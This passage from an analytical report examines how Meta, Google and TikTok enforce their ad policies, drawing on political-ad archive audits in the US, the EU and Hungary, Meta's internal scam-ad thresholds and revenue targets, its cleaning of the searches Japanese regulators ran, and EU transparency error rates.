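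These figures don't estimate how much violating advertising people see, which would require sampling ads that are running. The researchers chose blatant examples, and real advertisers may submit such ads rarely or disguise them better. The most recent of these tests dates from February 2025, and platforms may have changed their systems since.

Researchers can't tell from an approval how the platform scored the ad. The classifier may have misapplied the policy, or it may have given the ad a high score that was still below the threshold, such as the 95% certainty that Meta required for fraud.

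## Audits of public ad archives: political ads missed and mislabelled

A platform's ad library, the public archive of ads it has run, lets researchers study how it treats ads from real advertisers rather than test ads. Much of this work concerns political ads on Facebook. Facebook relies on advertisers to declare these ads but also looks for undeclared ones itself. Its political ad rule covers ads about social issues only if they try to influence public opinion.

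### Facebook in 2020 and 2021

For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues followed 33.8 million ads between July 2020 and February 2021. The ads came from 215,030 pages that had each run at least one ad Facebook knew to be political. At the time, non-political ads disappeared from Facebook's ad library when they stopped running, so the researchers checked it about once a day. They checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had labelled it political.

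The audit's error counts cover ads that advertisers hadn't declared and that had passed Facebook's first review. Facebook later labelled 72,678 of them as political and stopped showing them. Three researchers read a random sample of 300 of these labelled ads from the United States and judged that 166, or 55%, fell outside Facebook's definition of a political ad. To count the political ads Facebook had missed, the team picked out pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties or campaign organisations. Facebook's rule covers every ad made by such advertisers, so the researchers didn't have to judge each ad's content.

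| | Facebook detected it | Facebook missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | unknown |

These counts give rough estimates of 0.45 for precision and 0.22 for recall. Le Pochat and colleagues applied the American error rate to the whole world, though they suspect that Facebook made more mistakes elsewhere. They also counted the ads they couldn't agree on, 23% of the sample, as correct detections. They agreed that only 22% of the detected ads were political, so precision in the United States could be between 0.22 and 0.45.

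The recall figure counts correct detections from every kind of advertiser but counts missed ads only from clearly political pages. Facebook surely also missed some undeclared political ads from charities and companies, and counting those would lower recall. Among the clearly political pages alone, Facebook detected 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

The audit measures only how well Facebook corrected its first verdicts, because ads stopped at first review never entered the library and couldn't be counted. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers hadn't completed its identity checks. Some of these may have been the same ad resubmitted. If first review stopped nine in ten undeclared political ads, and later checks found 22% of the rest, Facebook would have caught 92% overall.

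Le Pochat and colleagues conclude that Facebook enforced its policy best in the United States, where it missed about 1% of the ads from political pages, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. But these percentages are shares of all the pages' ads, including those that advertisers declared as political. If advertisers in a country declare nearly all their ads, the miss rate there will be low even if Facebook detects almost none of the undeclared ones.

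| Ads from clearly political pages | United States | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared | 11,356 | 122,973 |
| Undeclared but later detected | 416 (3.7%) | 6,010 (4.9%) |
| Missed, as a share of all these pages' ads | 0.96% | 4.5% |

Facebook's later checks did no better in the United States than worldwide, but American political pages left fewer ads undeclared, perhaps because a stricter first review had forced them to declare them.

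Of the 166 ads that Facebook wrongly labelled political and blocked, 73 promoted ordinary products or services, and the researchers usually couldn't see why Facebook had flagged them. They attributed only six errors to a mistaken keyword, such as in an ad for a shop called "Mayors". Many other ads concerned health or COVID-19, where it is less obvious whether an ad is trying to influence public opinion.

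Most of the ads Facebook missed came from pages whose owners had chosen a category such as "Politician", an easy clue that Facebook overlooked. Le Pochat and colleagues recommend monitoring such pages more strictly, but note that advertisers could respond by choosing an unrelated category. They also note that their count of misses would fall to zero if Facebook detected every ad from the pages they had identified. The audit's measure is therefore also a proxy, because Facebook could get a perfect score on it while still missing political ads from pages with other categories.

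The speed of detection mattered as well as its accuracy. Half of the ads that Facebook detected within 14 days had run for less than two days, but together they drew more than 2 billion views. Facebook probably labelled another 49,263 ads only after they had finished running, which added them to the public record but was too late to protect anyone who saw them.

Detection had little visible effect on repeat offenders. The 75 pages with the most detected ads all kept advertising, and only 22 of them began declaring a larger share of their ads, often briefly. Facebook also paused political advertising in the United States after the November 2020 election. During the pause, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Some of those ads may not have been political, but Le Pochat and colleagues also examined five frequent offenders that had declared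 nearly all their ads before the election. Facebook detected 3% of the ads those pages ran afterwards.

### Sixteen EU countries in 2024

Since August 2023, Meta's library has included all ads aimed at people in the European Union, which makes missed political ads easier to find. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) used this data to study 16 EU countries. It estimates that Meta moderated only 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that over 60% of the ads Meta moderated as political were not political under its own guidelines.

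*No Embargo In Sight*, a related April 2024 report for AI Forensics by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, puts the first figure at under 5%. The report draws on an earlier article that Bouchaud wrote alone, so the two figures are successive estimates from overlapping research, not independent measurements of how Meta performed at different times.

Small changes in method can change such estimates a lot. For the AI Forensics report, the researchers labelled more than 3,000 ads by hand and trained a language model to decide from an ad's text whether it met Meta's definition. They then ran it on 30 million ads from January and February 2024. The model's F1 was 0.88 on held-out ads, but political ads made up a much larger share of that test set than of the library. In an interview for CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024), Bouchaud said about 2% of the 30 million ads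 were political.

Suppose there were really 400,000 undeclared political ads and Meta moderated 7.7% of them, or 30,800. If the researchers' model also wrongly flagged 0.75% of the 29.4 million other ads, it would add about 220,000 ads to the total. Meta's apparent rate would then fall to just under 5% with no change in its enforcement. This hypothetical example shows that a small error rate could account for the whole difference. By either figure, Meta missed more than nine in ten undeclared political ads.

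Meta missed some plainly political ads, moderating only 16.3% of the 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron. Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Meta moderated 22.8% of undeclared political ads in Ireland, the only English-speaking country they studied, compared with 3.9% in Hungary. Unlike the country comparison in the Facebook audit, these percentages exclude declared ads, so differences in advertisers' honesty can't directly explain the gap. However, the researchers' model may have been less accurate in Hungarian.

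To check for wrongful labels, the team read 100 moderated ads from each country and gave Meta the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They still judged about 60% to be outside the guidelines, close to Le Pochat and colleagues' 55%. They judged the same of more than half of the ads that advertisers had themselves declared political, compared with only 3% in Le Pochat and colleagues' American sample. European advertisers may have declared more ads out of caution, or the two teams may have read the rule differently, since people often disagree about what counts as political.

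Meta didn't always give copies of a correctly labelled ad the same label. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) had already documented similar inconsistencies on Facebook and Google. Bouchaud and colleagues showed that outsiders could link such ads by grouping translations, rewordings and near-copies. They found 3,826 pro-Russian ads aimed at France and Germany this way, and Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of them. Parts of the campaign belonged to the Doppelgänger operation. Meta had said in 2023 that it was monitoring this operation and that its impact on the platform was low.

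### Hungary and the EU ban

Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU in October 2025, citing "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties" created by a new EU regulation on political advertising (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Google had stopped in September, and TikTok had banned political ads in 2019.

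In the 2020–21 audit, advertisers themselves had declared about 98% of the ads that Facebook listed as political. When a platform bans political ads, law-abiding advertisers stop running them and the others have no reason to declare theirs, so the platform must find the remaining ads by itself. Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026 tested whether Meta could do this.

The ban did remove a lot of advertising. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) found that most major Hungarian political advertisers had no active ads left or ran ads that were far less political. Political Capital, the Budapest research institute that employs the authors, then followed the advertisers that carried on.

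The best-documented case is a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), which Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Enforcement Gap*. The page appeared in February 2026 and ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos in one constituency. The videos promoted the Two-Tailed Dog Party, a small opposition party, and most of them criticised the main opposition party, TISZA. The Two-Tailed Dog Party denied any connection, and the researchers couldn't identify who ran the page. They suspect the aim was to split the opposition vote, but TISZA's candidate won the seat.

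Meta classified all 121 ads as political and removed some of them while they were running, but the page still had at least one active ad on each of the 50 days from 20 February to 10 April. Each video ran for 8 to 22 days, and up to 17 ads for the same video were active at once. One ad reached 158,687 accounts, in a constituency with about 76,000 registered voters. Reach counts accounts rather than voters, and Meta has to infer where people are, so many of those accounts must have belonged to people who couldn't vote there.

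### How every ad can be detected while the ban fails

Meta eventually classified all 121 ads on this page correctly, so its recall per ad was 100%. The ban still failed to stop the campaign on all 50 days, because each removal ended only one ad and the next ad got a fresh review.

The number of ads running on an average day is

active ads = ads launched per day × average days each ad runs.

The page launched 37 ads for its fourth video over 11 days, and each ran for one to three days. If they ran for two days on average, about seven would have been active on a typical day. Removing ads twice as quickly would halve that number, but the advertiser could make up the difference by launching twice as many. Only stopping new ads at first review, or stopping the advertiser, would bring the number to zero.

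Voltsichina and colleagues found that after an ad ended, a new ad for the same video started that day or the next in 111 of 116 cases. They think this best fits a deliberate attempt to defeat Meta's removals. The figure is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the fourth video's new ads were never more than two days apart. Any of its ads that ended before the last launch would have been followed by a new one within a day, even if it had expired. Meta's library often doesn't distinguish removal from expiry. The unbroken 50 days are better evidence, because they show that the ban failed regardless of why each ad ended.

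Meta had even more trouble linking ads across pages. A page called Nem a mi háborúnk ("Not Our War") promoted an AI-generated video about a soldier's death, and by 28 February Meta had removed ten of the page's ads for it as political. That day, a one-day-old page began advertising the same video to the same constituency, with an ad that ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. The researchers don't claim that the same people ran both pages, but a check for identical videos would not have required that information.

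Meta did respond more often as Not Our War's campaign went on:

| Month in 2026 | Ads launched by Not Our War | Ads Meta removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| February | 233 | 175 | 75% |
| March | 76 | 65 | 86% |

Enforcement improved greatly by the usual measure, but the page still launched 76 ads in March, a month after Meta began removing most of its ads. Voltsichina and colleagues describe removals as a routine loss for the operators rather than a barrier.

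They found no visible sign that Meta had acted against the pages themselves during the campaign. By August 2026, three of the four pages they studied were unavailable and the fourth was empty, but either Meta or the operators could have done this. Their report includes no response from Meta.

If about 60% of Meta's political labels in the EU were still wrong, as in 2024, a rule that suspended any page after a few labels would also suspend many honest advertisers. Blocking exact copies of a video would be safer. Meta reached the same verdict on every Kutyakalandok ad, so it had unusually good grounds for blocking the rest.

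### Other counts from Hungary

The other Hungarian monitors found detection rates from 10% to 95%. Several of their counts concern the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group with ties to the government that promoted AI-generated videos attacking TISZA's leader. Hunyadi and colleagues published the first count, and Krekó and Molnár updated it in a later piece, also called *The Houdini Ads*. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) gives a third. Political Capital also produced the count for candidates of Fidesz, then the governing party, and SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports it.

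| Advertiser and period | Ads | Meta treated as political | Not treated as political |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEM, October to 4 December 2025 | 76 | 47 (62%) | 29 |
| NEM, October to mid-February 2026 | 94 | 89 (95%) | 5 |
| NEM, October to late March 2026 | 183 | about 154 (84%) | about 29 |
| 14 Fidesz candidates, January 2026 | 181 | 19 (10%) | 162 |
| Kutyakalandok, February to April 2026 | 121 | 121 (100%) | 0 |

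The three rows for NEM overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Late labelling also explains part of the rise from 62% to 95%. NEM launched only 18 ads between the first and second counts, so at least 71 of the 89 labelled ads date from the first period. Meta had acted on only 47 ads from that period by 4 December, so it labelled at least 24 later. Krekó and Molnár confirm that Meta labelled some ads after they had ended. By mid-February, NEM had spent at least 56 million forints, about €148,000, on the 89 ads.

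A count taken in December would have made Meta look much worse than one taken in February, although the later labels didn't help people who had already seen the ads. The share of views that came before Meta acted would be a better measure of protection. Outsiders can't calculate it, because the library doesn't record when Meta added each label.

Meta also reached different verdicts on identical material. NEM promoted one video in 30 versions that differed only in target audience, and Meta classified 21 as political and nine as not. Of the 47 ads that Meta had removed by early December, ten had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. Every version used the same video, so something else must explain the split between them, perhaps the timing of checks, user reports or chance variation in review.

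The Fidesz candidates had the lowest detection rate by far. Their ads avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events and the candidates' own images. A classifier based on political words or symbols would detect little in them, but Meta's definition has long included any ad made by a candidate. Liberties found in an earlier monitoring report that Meta usually classified ads by their content rather than by their advertiser. Le Pochat and colleagues had identified the same weakness when Facebook missed ads from pages that called themselves political.

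The ban also stopped some advertisers who wanted to correct political falsehoods. Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking outlet, told SEE Check that Meta at first approved none of its ads. Meta later approved most of its ads on Croatian and European politics, but rejected all those for articles about President Trump's threats towards Greenland. These rejections may have been correct under the written policy, which bans ads on political subjects whatever their purpose. If so, the approvals were inconsistent with the policy.

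Cyprus had a problem similar to Hungary's. The Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory studied the country's May 2026 election and found that Meta and TikTok had repeatedly sold political ads to candidates and anonymous buyers, despite their bans on such ads (described in Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*).

### How Meta, Google and TikTok responded to reports

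Political Capital also reported suspected violations to the platforms. Meta removed 73% of the 1,739 items the institute reported, and 61% of the ads among them. It usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. These removal rates don't measure what share of violating ads Meta would have found without the reports.

Google did not reply to emails about 15 ads for a government petition campaign and removed none of them. According to Voltsichina and colleagues, the ads were nearly identical to ones that Meta had removed after similar reports. Fifteen ads from one campaign are too few to estimate Google's overall accuracy, but they show that two companies with similar bans reached opposite results on almost the same material.

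In Google's ad library, Hunyadi and colleagues found political ads under categories such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Finance", and sometimes found identical ads in different categories. Google had also moved some older ads out of its "Political" category without explaining why. Counting political ads by category would therefore give a lower total after the move, even though the ads had not changed.

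Political Capital referred a network of 105 accounts that appeared to be working together to TikTok, which replied that it had detected no current violations but didn't explain how it had investigated. The case did not concern ads, so it provides little evidence about TikTok's ad review. Liberties warns that the shortage of documented political ads on TikTok could reflect good enforcement, few attempts to run them or poor access for researchers.

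### What an archive can and cannot show

Archives are good for finding ads that ran despite violating policy. Anyone can look up the Hungarian ads, see that a video appeared many times and compare how Meta treated each copy. These records are stronger evidence about real advertising than a few test submissions. Bouchaud and colleagues say Meta's library is more complete than its competitors'.

Archives are much worse for calculating error rates, because what they contain depends partly on the verdicts that researchers want to check. Outside the EU, a political ad that Meta misses can disappear from the archive when it stops running, while one that Meta detects stays for seven years. The stored political ads were all either declared by advertisers or detected by Meta, so a researcher who searched only those would find none that both had missed. Le Pochat and colleagues avoided this problem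 by collecting ads while they were active. They still missed about a quarter of the ads that Facebook listed as political, partly because the library didn't load all the ads from very large advertisers.

Spending figures have the same bias. *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024), by the British newsroom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found thousands of misleading political ads. Figures for views and spending were available for only 300 of them, less than 3%, because Meta had labelled only those as political. The busiest account had posted 537 ads, and Meta had taken down 38 of them. Meta replied that its policies forbid the deceptive use of public figures' images and that "we remove these ads when detected".

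Missed ads are easier to find in the EU, but the record is still incomplete. Meta's library shows only an ad's current label. Voltsichina and colleagues repeatedly saw a label appear between visits, sometimes after the ad had stopped. Liberties reports that the deletion of terminated ads on Google has made audits much harder, so if Google enforced its rules better, outsiders would have less evidence of violations. A company can also make its archive look cleaner by removing the ads that outsiders are most likely to search for, as Meta reportedly did with scam ads.

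No ad library includes the ads a platform blocked before they ran or the scores it gave to the ads it approved. Archives, like test submissions, therefore leave it unclear why a violating ad passed.

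## Company records: thresholds, targets and published figures

Outsiders seldom learn what score a platform gave an ad or how high a score must be before the platform acts. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* made some of this public for Meta. It draws on internal documents that the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote between 2021 and 2025.

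Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Probable scammers who scored lower could keep advertising, but Meta made them pay more to win its ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". The 95% rule applies to advertisers, so it doesn't show what score Meta requires to block a single ad.

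In December 2024 Meta's staff estimated that the company showed users "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. Staff put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. They also projected that a wider group of ads, covering scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to give it. The objection is plausible because any count of suspicious ads will include legitimate ones. In the hypothetical set of a million ads, more than half of those flagged were permitted. But without the lower figure, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the projection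 was slightly or several times too high.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *C*_block the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and *C*_miss the cost of leaving a fraudster active. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_block, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*_miss. Banning is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss).

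If the right-hand side is 0.95, *C*_block must be 19 times *C*_miss, so a platform that bans only at 95% treats one wrongful ban as equal in harm to 19 missed fraudsters. A threshold of 80% would imply a ratio of 4, and a threshold of 50% would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Out of 1,000 advertisers who each score 90%, about 900 are fraudsters. A platform with a 95% threshold leaves all 1,000 active to avoid banning the other 100.

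This calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If 99% of the advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters, the implied ratio is 99, and if only 80% are, it is 4. Reuters does not report how accurate the scores were.

Penalty bids also change the calculation, because Meta's alternative to a ban was a higher price. Suppose the higher price halves the harm a fraudster does and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. A 95% threshold then implies a ratio of 19 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 11. Stone said that tests after the change found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the penalty probably did some good. The penalty also increased what Meta earned from each scam ad it still sold, which offset part of the lost revenue.

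The ratio also depends on whose costs count. A missed fraudster's cost to society includes victims' losses, but these affect Meta only indirectly, through fines, lawsuits and users who leave. Meta loses a paying customer whenever it bans an advertiser, even if the ban is correct.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. The manager in charge noted that the allowance covered both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. If staff treated it as a limit, banning a large fraudster would have used more of the allowance than wrongly banning a small shop.

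The allowance equals about 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from higher-risk scam ads. But the team could have removed more than 4% of those ads, because another advertiser usually buys the space a banned advertiser leaves, so Meta loses only the difference in price.

Meta was also more lenient towards big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. If verdicts were independent and 2% of violating ads passed review, an advertiser allowed eight strikes would have a 15% chance of getting a violating ad through, and one allowed 500 would almost certainly succeed.

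### A high threshold or the wrong target

A lower threshold would remove more of the advertisers who score 90%, but it wouldn't help with scams that the training labels treat as permitted, because those may score close to zero.

According to Meta's documents, police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there in autumn 2024. Meta's staff concluded that 23% broke the written policy, while the other 77% "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The scams Meta left alone included offers of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets, and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. Reviewers who followed the written policy would label these ads as permitted.

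The 77% doesn't measure how much fraud the written policy fails to cover, because police chose the examples and Meta was more likely to have already removed scams that its policy did cover. But the policy did fail to cover some blatant scams. In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and one document included the line "current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

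A scam ad can also run after the classifier has flagged it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a December 2025 story about Meta's business in China, where the company sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies. When Meta's software flagged ads from these agencies, the ads kept running until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Meta's staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to get "massive impressions".

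Horwitz tested this by buying ads that promised a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads ran for a week through accounts linked to the Chinese agencies and reached more than 20,000 people. In an early test without such an account, Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately. The test was small, but it suggests the type of account mattered more than whether the software could recognise the offer.

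Meta's enforcement against Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that it could have blocked more banned ads. Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from these advertisers came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had halved the share within six months using tools it already had, so it was technically able to block many of the ads behind the 19%.

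In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had generated $28 million from violating ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts that had the agencies' protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said the figures in the document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

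### Targets measured as a share of revenue

Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Revenue share is easy to track but is a weak proxy for what users see.

The share of revenue that comes from banned ads falls if revenue from other ads grows. Meta's total revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025. If revenue from banned ads had stayed at $16.6 billion, or 10.1% of the 2024 total, it would have made up about 8.3% of $200 billion. Growth alone would have achieved almost two-thirds of the reduction planned for 2025, without Meta removing any more scams.

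Penalty bids distort the measure in the other direction. If Meta showed half as many scam ads but charged twice as much for each, its revenue from them would stay the same. Counting how often scam ads are shown, or estimating victims' losses, would avoid both problems.

### Cleaning the results that regulators check

According to a Reuters story of 31 December 2025, reprinted in Carrier Management, Meta's staff realised in 2024 that Japanese regulators were searching the company's ad library for scams as a "simple test" of its enforcement. To prepare, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

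Staff wrote in their documents about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A legislator from Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan didn't adopt the compulsory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared, though the documents don't establish that the clean-up was the reason. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

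Goodhart's law applies here to a measure used for oversight. The number of scam ads in a regulator's search results is a proxy for the number on the whole platform, and it works only if Meta treats the ads that regulators search for like all the others. If 100,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' keywords find 5,000 of them, Meta can clear the search results by deleting those 5,000 while the other 95% keep running. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial failure, though here the opponent is the platform rather than the advertisers.

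Stone called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. Stone said Meta also removes them from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means "there are fewer scam ads on the platform". Deleting these ads does remove them from the platform, and searching for celebrities' names is a sensible way to find scams. But in that reply, Stone didn't address the size of the reduction. In the example, scams on the platform fall by 5%, while a regulator relying on searches would see a fall of 100%.

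Meta also changed its ad library so that searches now show only active ads by default, which hides ads that Meta has already blocked. Whenever an ad appears in a new search, Meta's systems check it again. This catches some real scams, but it also makes the ads people search for cleaner than the ones nobody looks up. Regulators could test for this by comparing results for their usual keywords with results for new ones, or avoid the problem by sampling live ads at random.

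### User reports and removals

In November 2025 Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and in December gave a figure of 50% over the past year. The number of reports depends on users as well as on scams:

reports = scam ad views × share recognised as scams × share of those reported.

If views of scam ads fell by 25% and the share of views that led to a report fell by 44%, reports would drop by 58%. The reporting rate could fall because scams had become more convincing or because people had given up on reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports concerned messages rather than ads, but people who get no response when they report a message may not bother to report scam ads.

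The drop in user reports after penalty bids may be better evidence than the worldwide trend. If Meta compared suspected scammers who were charged more with similar ones who paid the normal price, differences in users' willingness to report would largely cancel out, but Stone didn't explain how Meta ran its tests.

Meta also publishes removal figures. According to *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, a spokesperson said the company had removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like the share of blocked ads that Google stopped before anyone saw them, the 92% covers only ads the company caught, and it can rise even when protection gets worse. Suppose 100 scam ads are running, and Meta removes 40 before anyone reports them and another 10 after user reports. The figure is 80%. If users become discouraged and their reports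 lead to only two removals, the figure rises to 95%, while the number of scam ads left running grows from 50 to 58.

Removal totals are ambiguous for a different reason. Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That total could mean that Meta was finding most of these ads, or that advertisers were submitting a very large number of them.

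### Google's Ads Safety Report

Of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed in 2025, 602 million, or about 7%, broke the policies most closely associated with scams. The largest category was "Abusing the Ad Network", with 1.29 billion. An ad can count under several policies, so adding up the categories doesn't give the number of ads.

The total also depends on whether Google acts against ads or accounts. The table uses annual figures from PPC Land.

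| Year | Ads blocked or removed | Accounts suspended | Ads per suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 12.7 million | 433 |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 39.2 million | 130 |
| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million | 333 |

If Google suspends a fraudster who would have submitted 1,000 ads, those ads never appear in its count of blocked ads. That may help explain why blocked ads fell slightly in 2024 while suspensions tripled, and why both trends reversed in 2025. A rise in blocked ads could mean better detection, more violating submissions or slower action against accounts.

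Google's claim that it cut incorrect suspensions by 80% is more informative than the totals. Suspensions overall fell by only 36%, so if both figures cover the same kinds of account, the share of suspensions that were incorrect fell by about 69%. Google doesn't explain how it identified incorrect suspensions. If it counted successful appeals, the count would leave out wrongly suspended advertisers who never appealed.

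Google also acted on more than four times as many user reports as in 2024. It doesn't give the number of reports it received, so the increase could reflect faster work, more complaints or more bad ads reaching users. It also doesn't estimate how many violating ads ran. Even if Google stopped 99% of all violating ads before they ran, the remaining 1% could amount to about 80 million ads a year.

### Error rates under EU law

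The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish removal counts and other data, which the European Commission says include "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the largest platforms now report twice a year in a common format, with data by type of content, country and month. The first of these reports were due at the end of February 2026.

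An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions it covers. The hypothetical classifier that reviewed a million ads, with 95% recall and 9,900 wrongful blocks, has several error rates:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts among all ads | 10,400 / 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Wrongful blocks among flagged ads | 9,900 / 19,400 | 51% |
| Missed violations among violating ads | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
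| Blocks reversed on appeal, if a tenth of wrongly blocked advertisers appeal and win | 990 / 19,400 | 5% |

A platform that measured errors by reversals on appeal could report an error rate of 5% even if half of its blocks were wrong. That rate would leave out missed violations, and it would fall if the platform made appeals harder. This matters for Meta because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the Digital Services Act.

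A combined rate for ads and ordinary posts would hide differences between the two review systems, such as those AI Forensics found when it re-uploaded pornographic ads as posts. The volumes of platforms' decisions on subjects such as scams and fraud are as ambiguous as Meta's removal counts, although the European Commission says the common format makes them easy to compare.

Orders from public authorities are an even weaker guide to how many scams run. In its August 2025 report on Facebook, Meta (2025) lists 1,965 orders to act against illegal content, of which 407 concerned fraud and scams. The Commission later found that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. The 407 orders measure how often authorities used this procedure against fraud and scams, and a single order could cover one ad or many.

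### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Authorities in the United States have used Meta's internal estimates in lawsuits against it. In December 2025, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice announced, in *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, what it called the first suit by an attorney general over scams on Meta's platforms. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026. In May, Santa Clara County (2026) filed a suit in California that cites the 15 billion daily scam ads and the $7 billion in annual revenue.

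Santa Clara County also treats Meta's public reassurances about ad review as part of the alleged misconduct, according to The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). Meta disputes the county's claims and plans to fight the suit, a spokesperson told the Mountain View Voice.

Rhode Island followed with its own lawsuit on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state accuses Meta of charging suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them, and of helping some scammers with its AI advertising tools. In Horwitz's earlier test, Meta's software suggested new versions of his ad with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The state also cites an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in Meta's library in more than 2,000 versions. It is seeking civil penalties,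 refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

These cases have yet to establish that Meta broke the law, and private plaintiffs have had mixed results. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action because federal securities law barred its state-law claims. The ruling didn't decide whether Meta's ad review was adequate. In a separate appeal by Facebook users who lost money to fake ads, Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The users reply that Meta can keep scammers off its platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Stopping every scam is probably impossible, but Meta still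 decides how many to accept when it sets a threshold of 95%.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to properly assess scam tactics such as fake celebrity endorsements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta also lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and adequate tools for users to report such ads. The Commission wants Meta to identify advertisers, train human reviewers better and make it easy to report many suspected scams at once. Better reporting tools might increase user reports even as scams became rarer.

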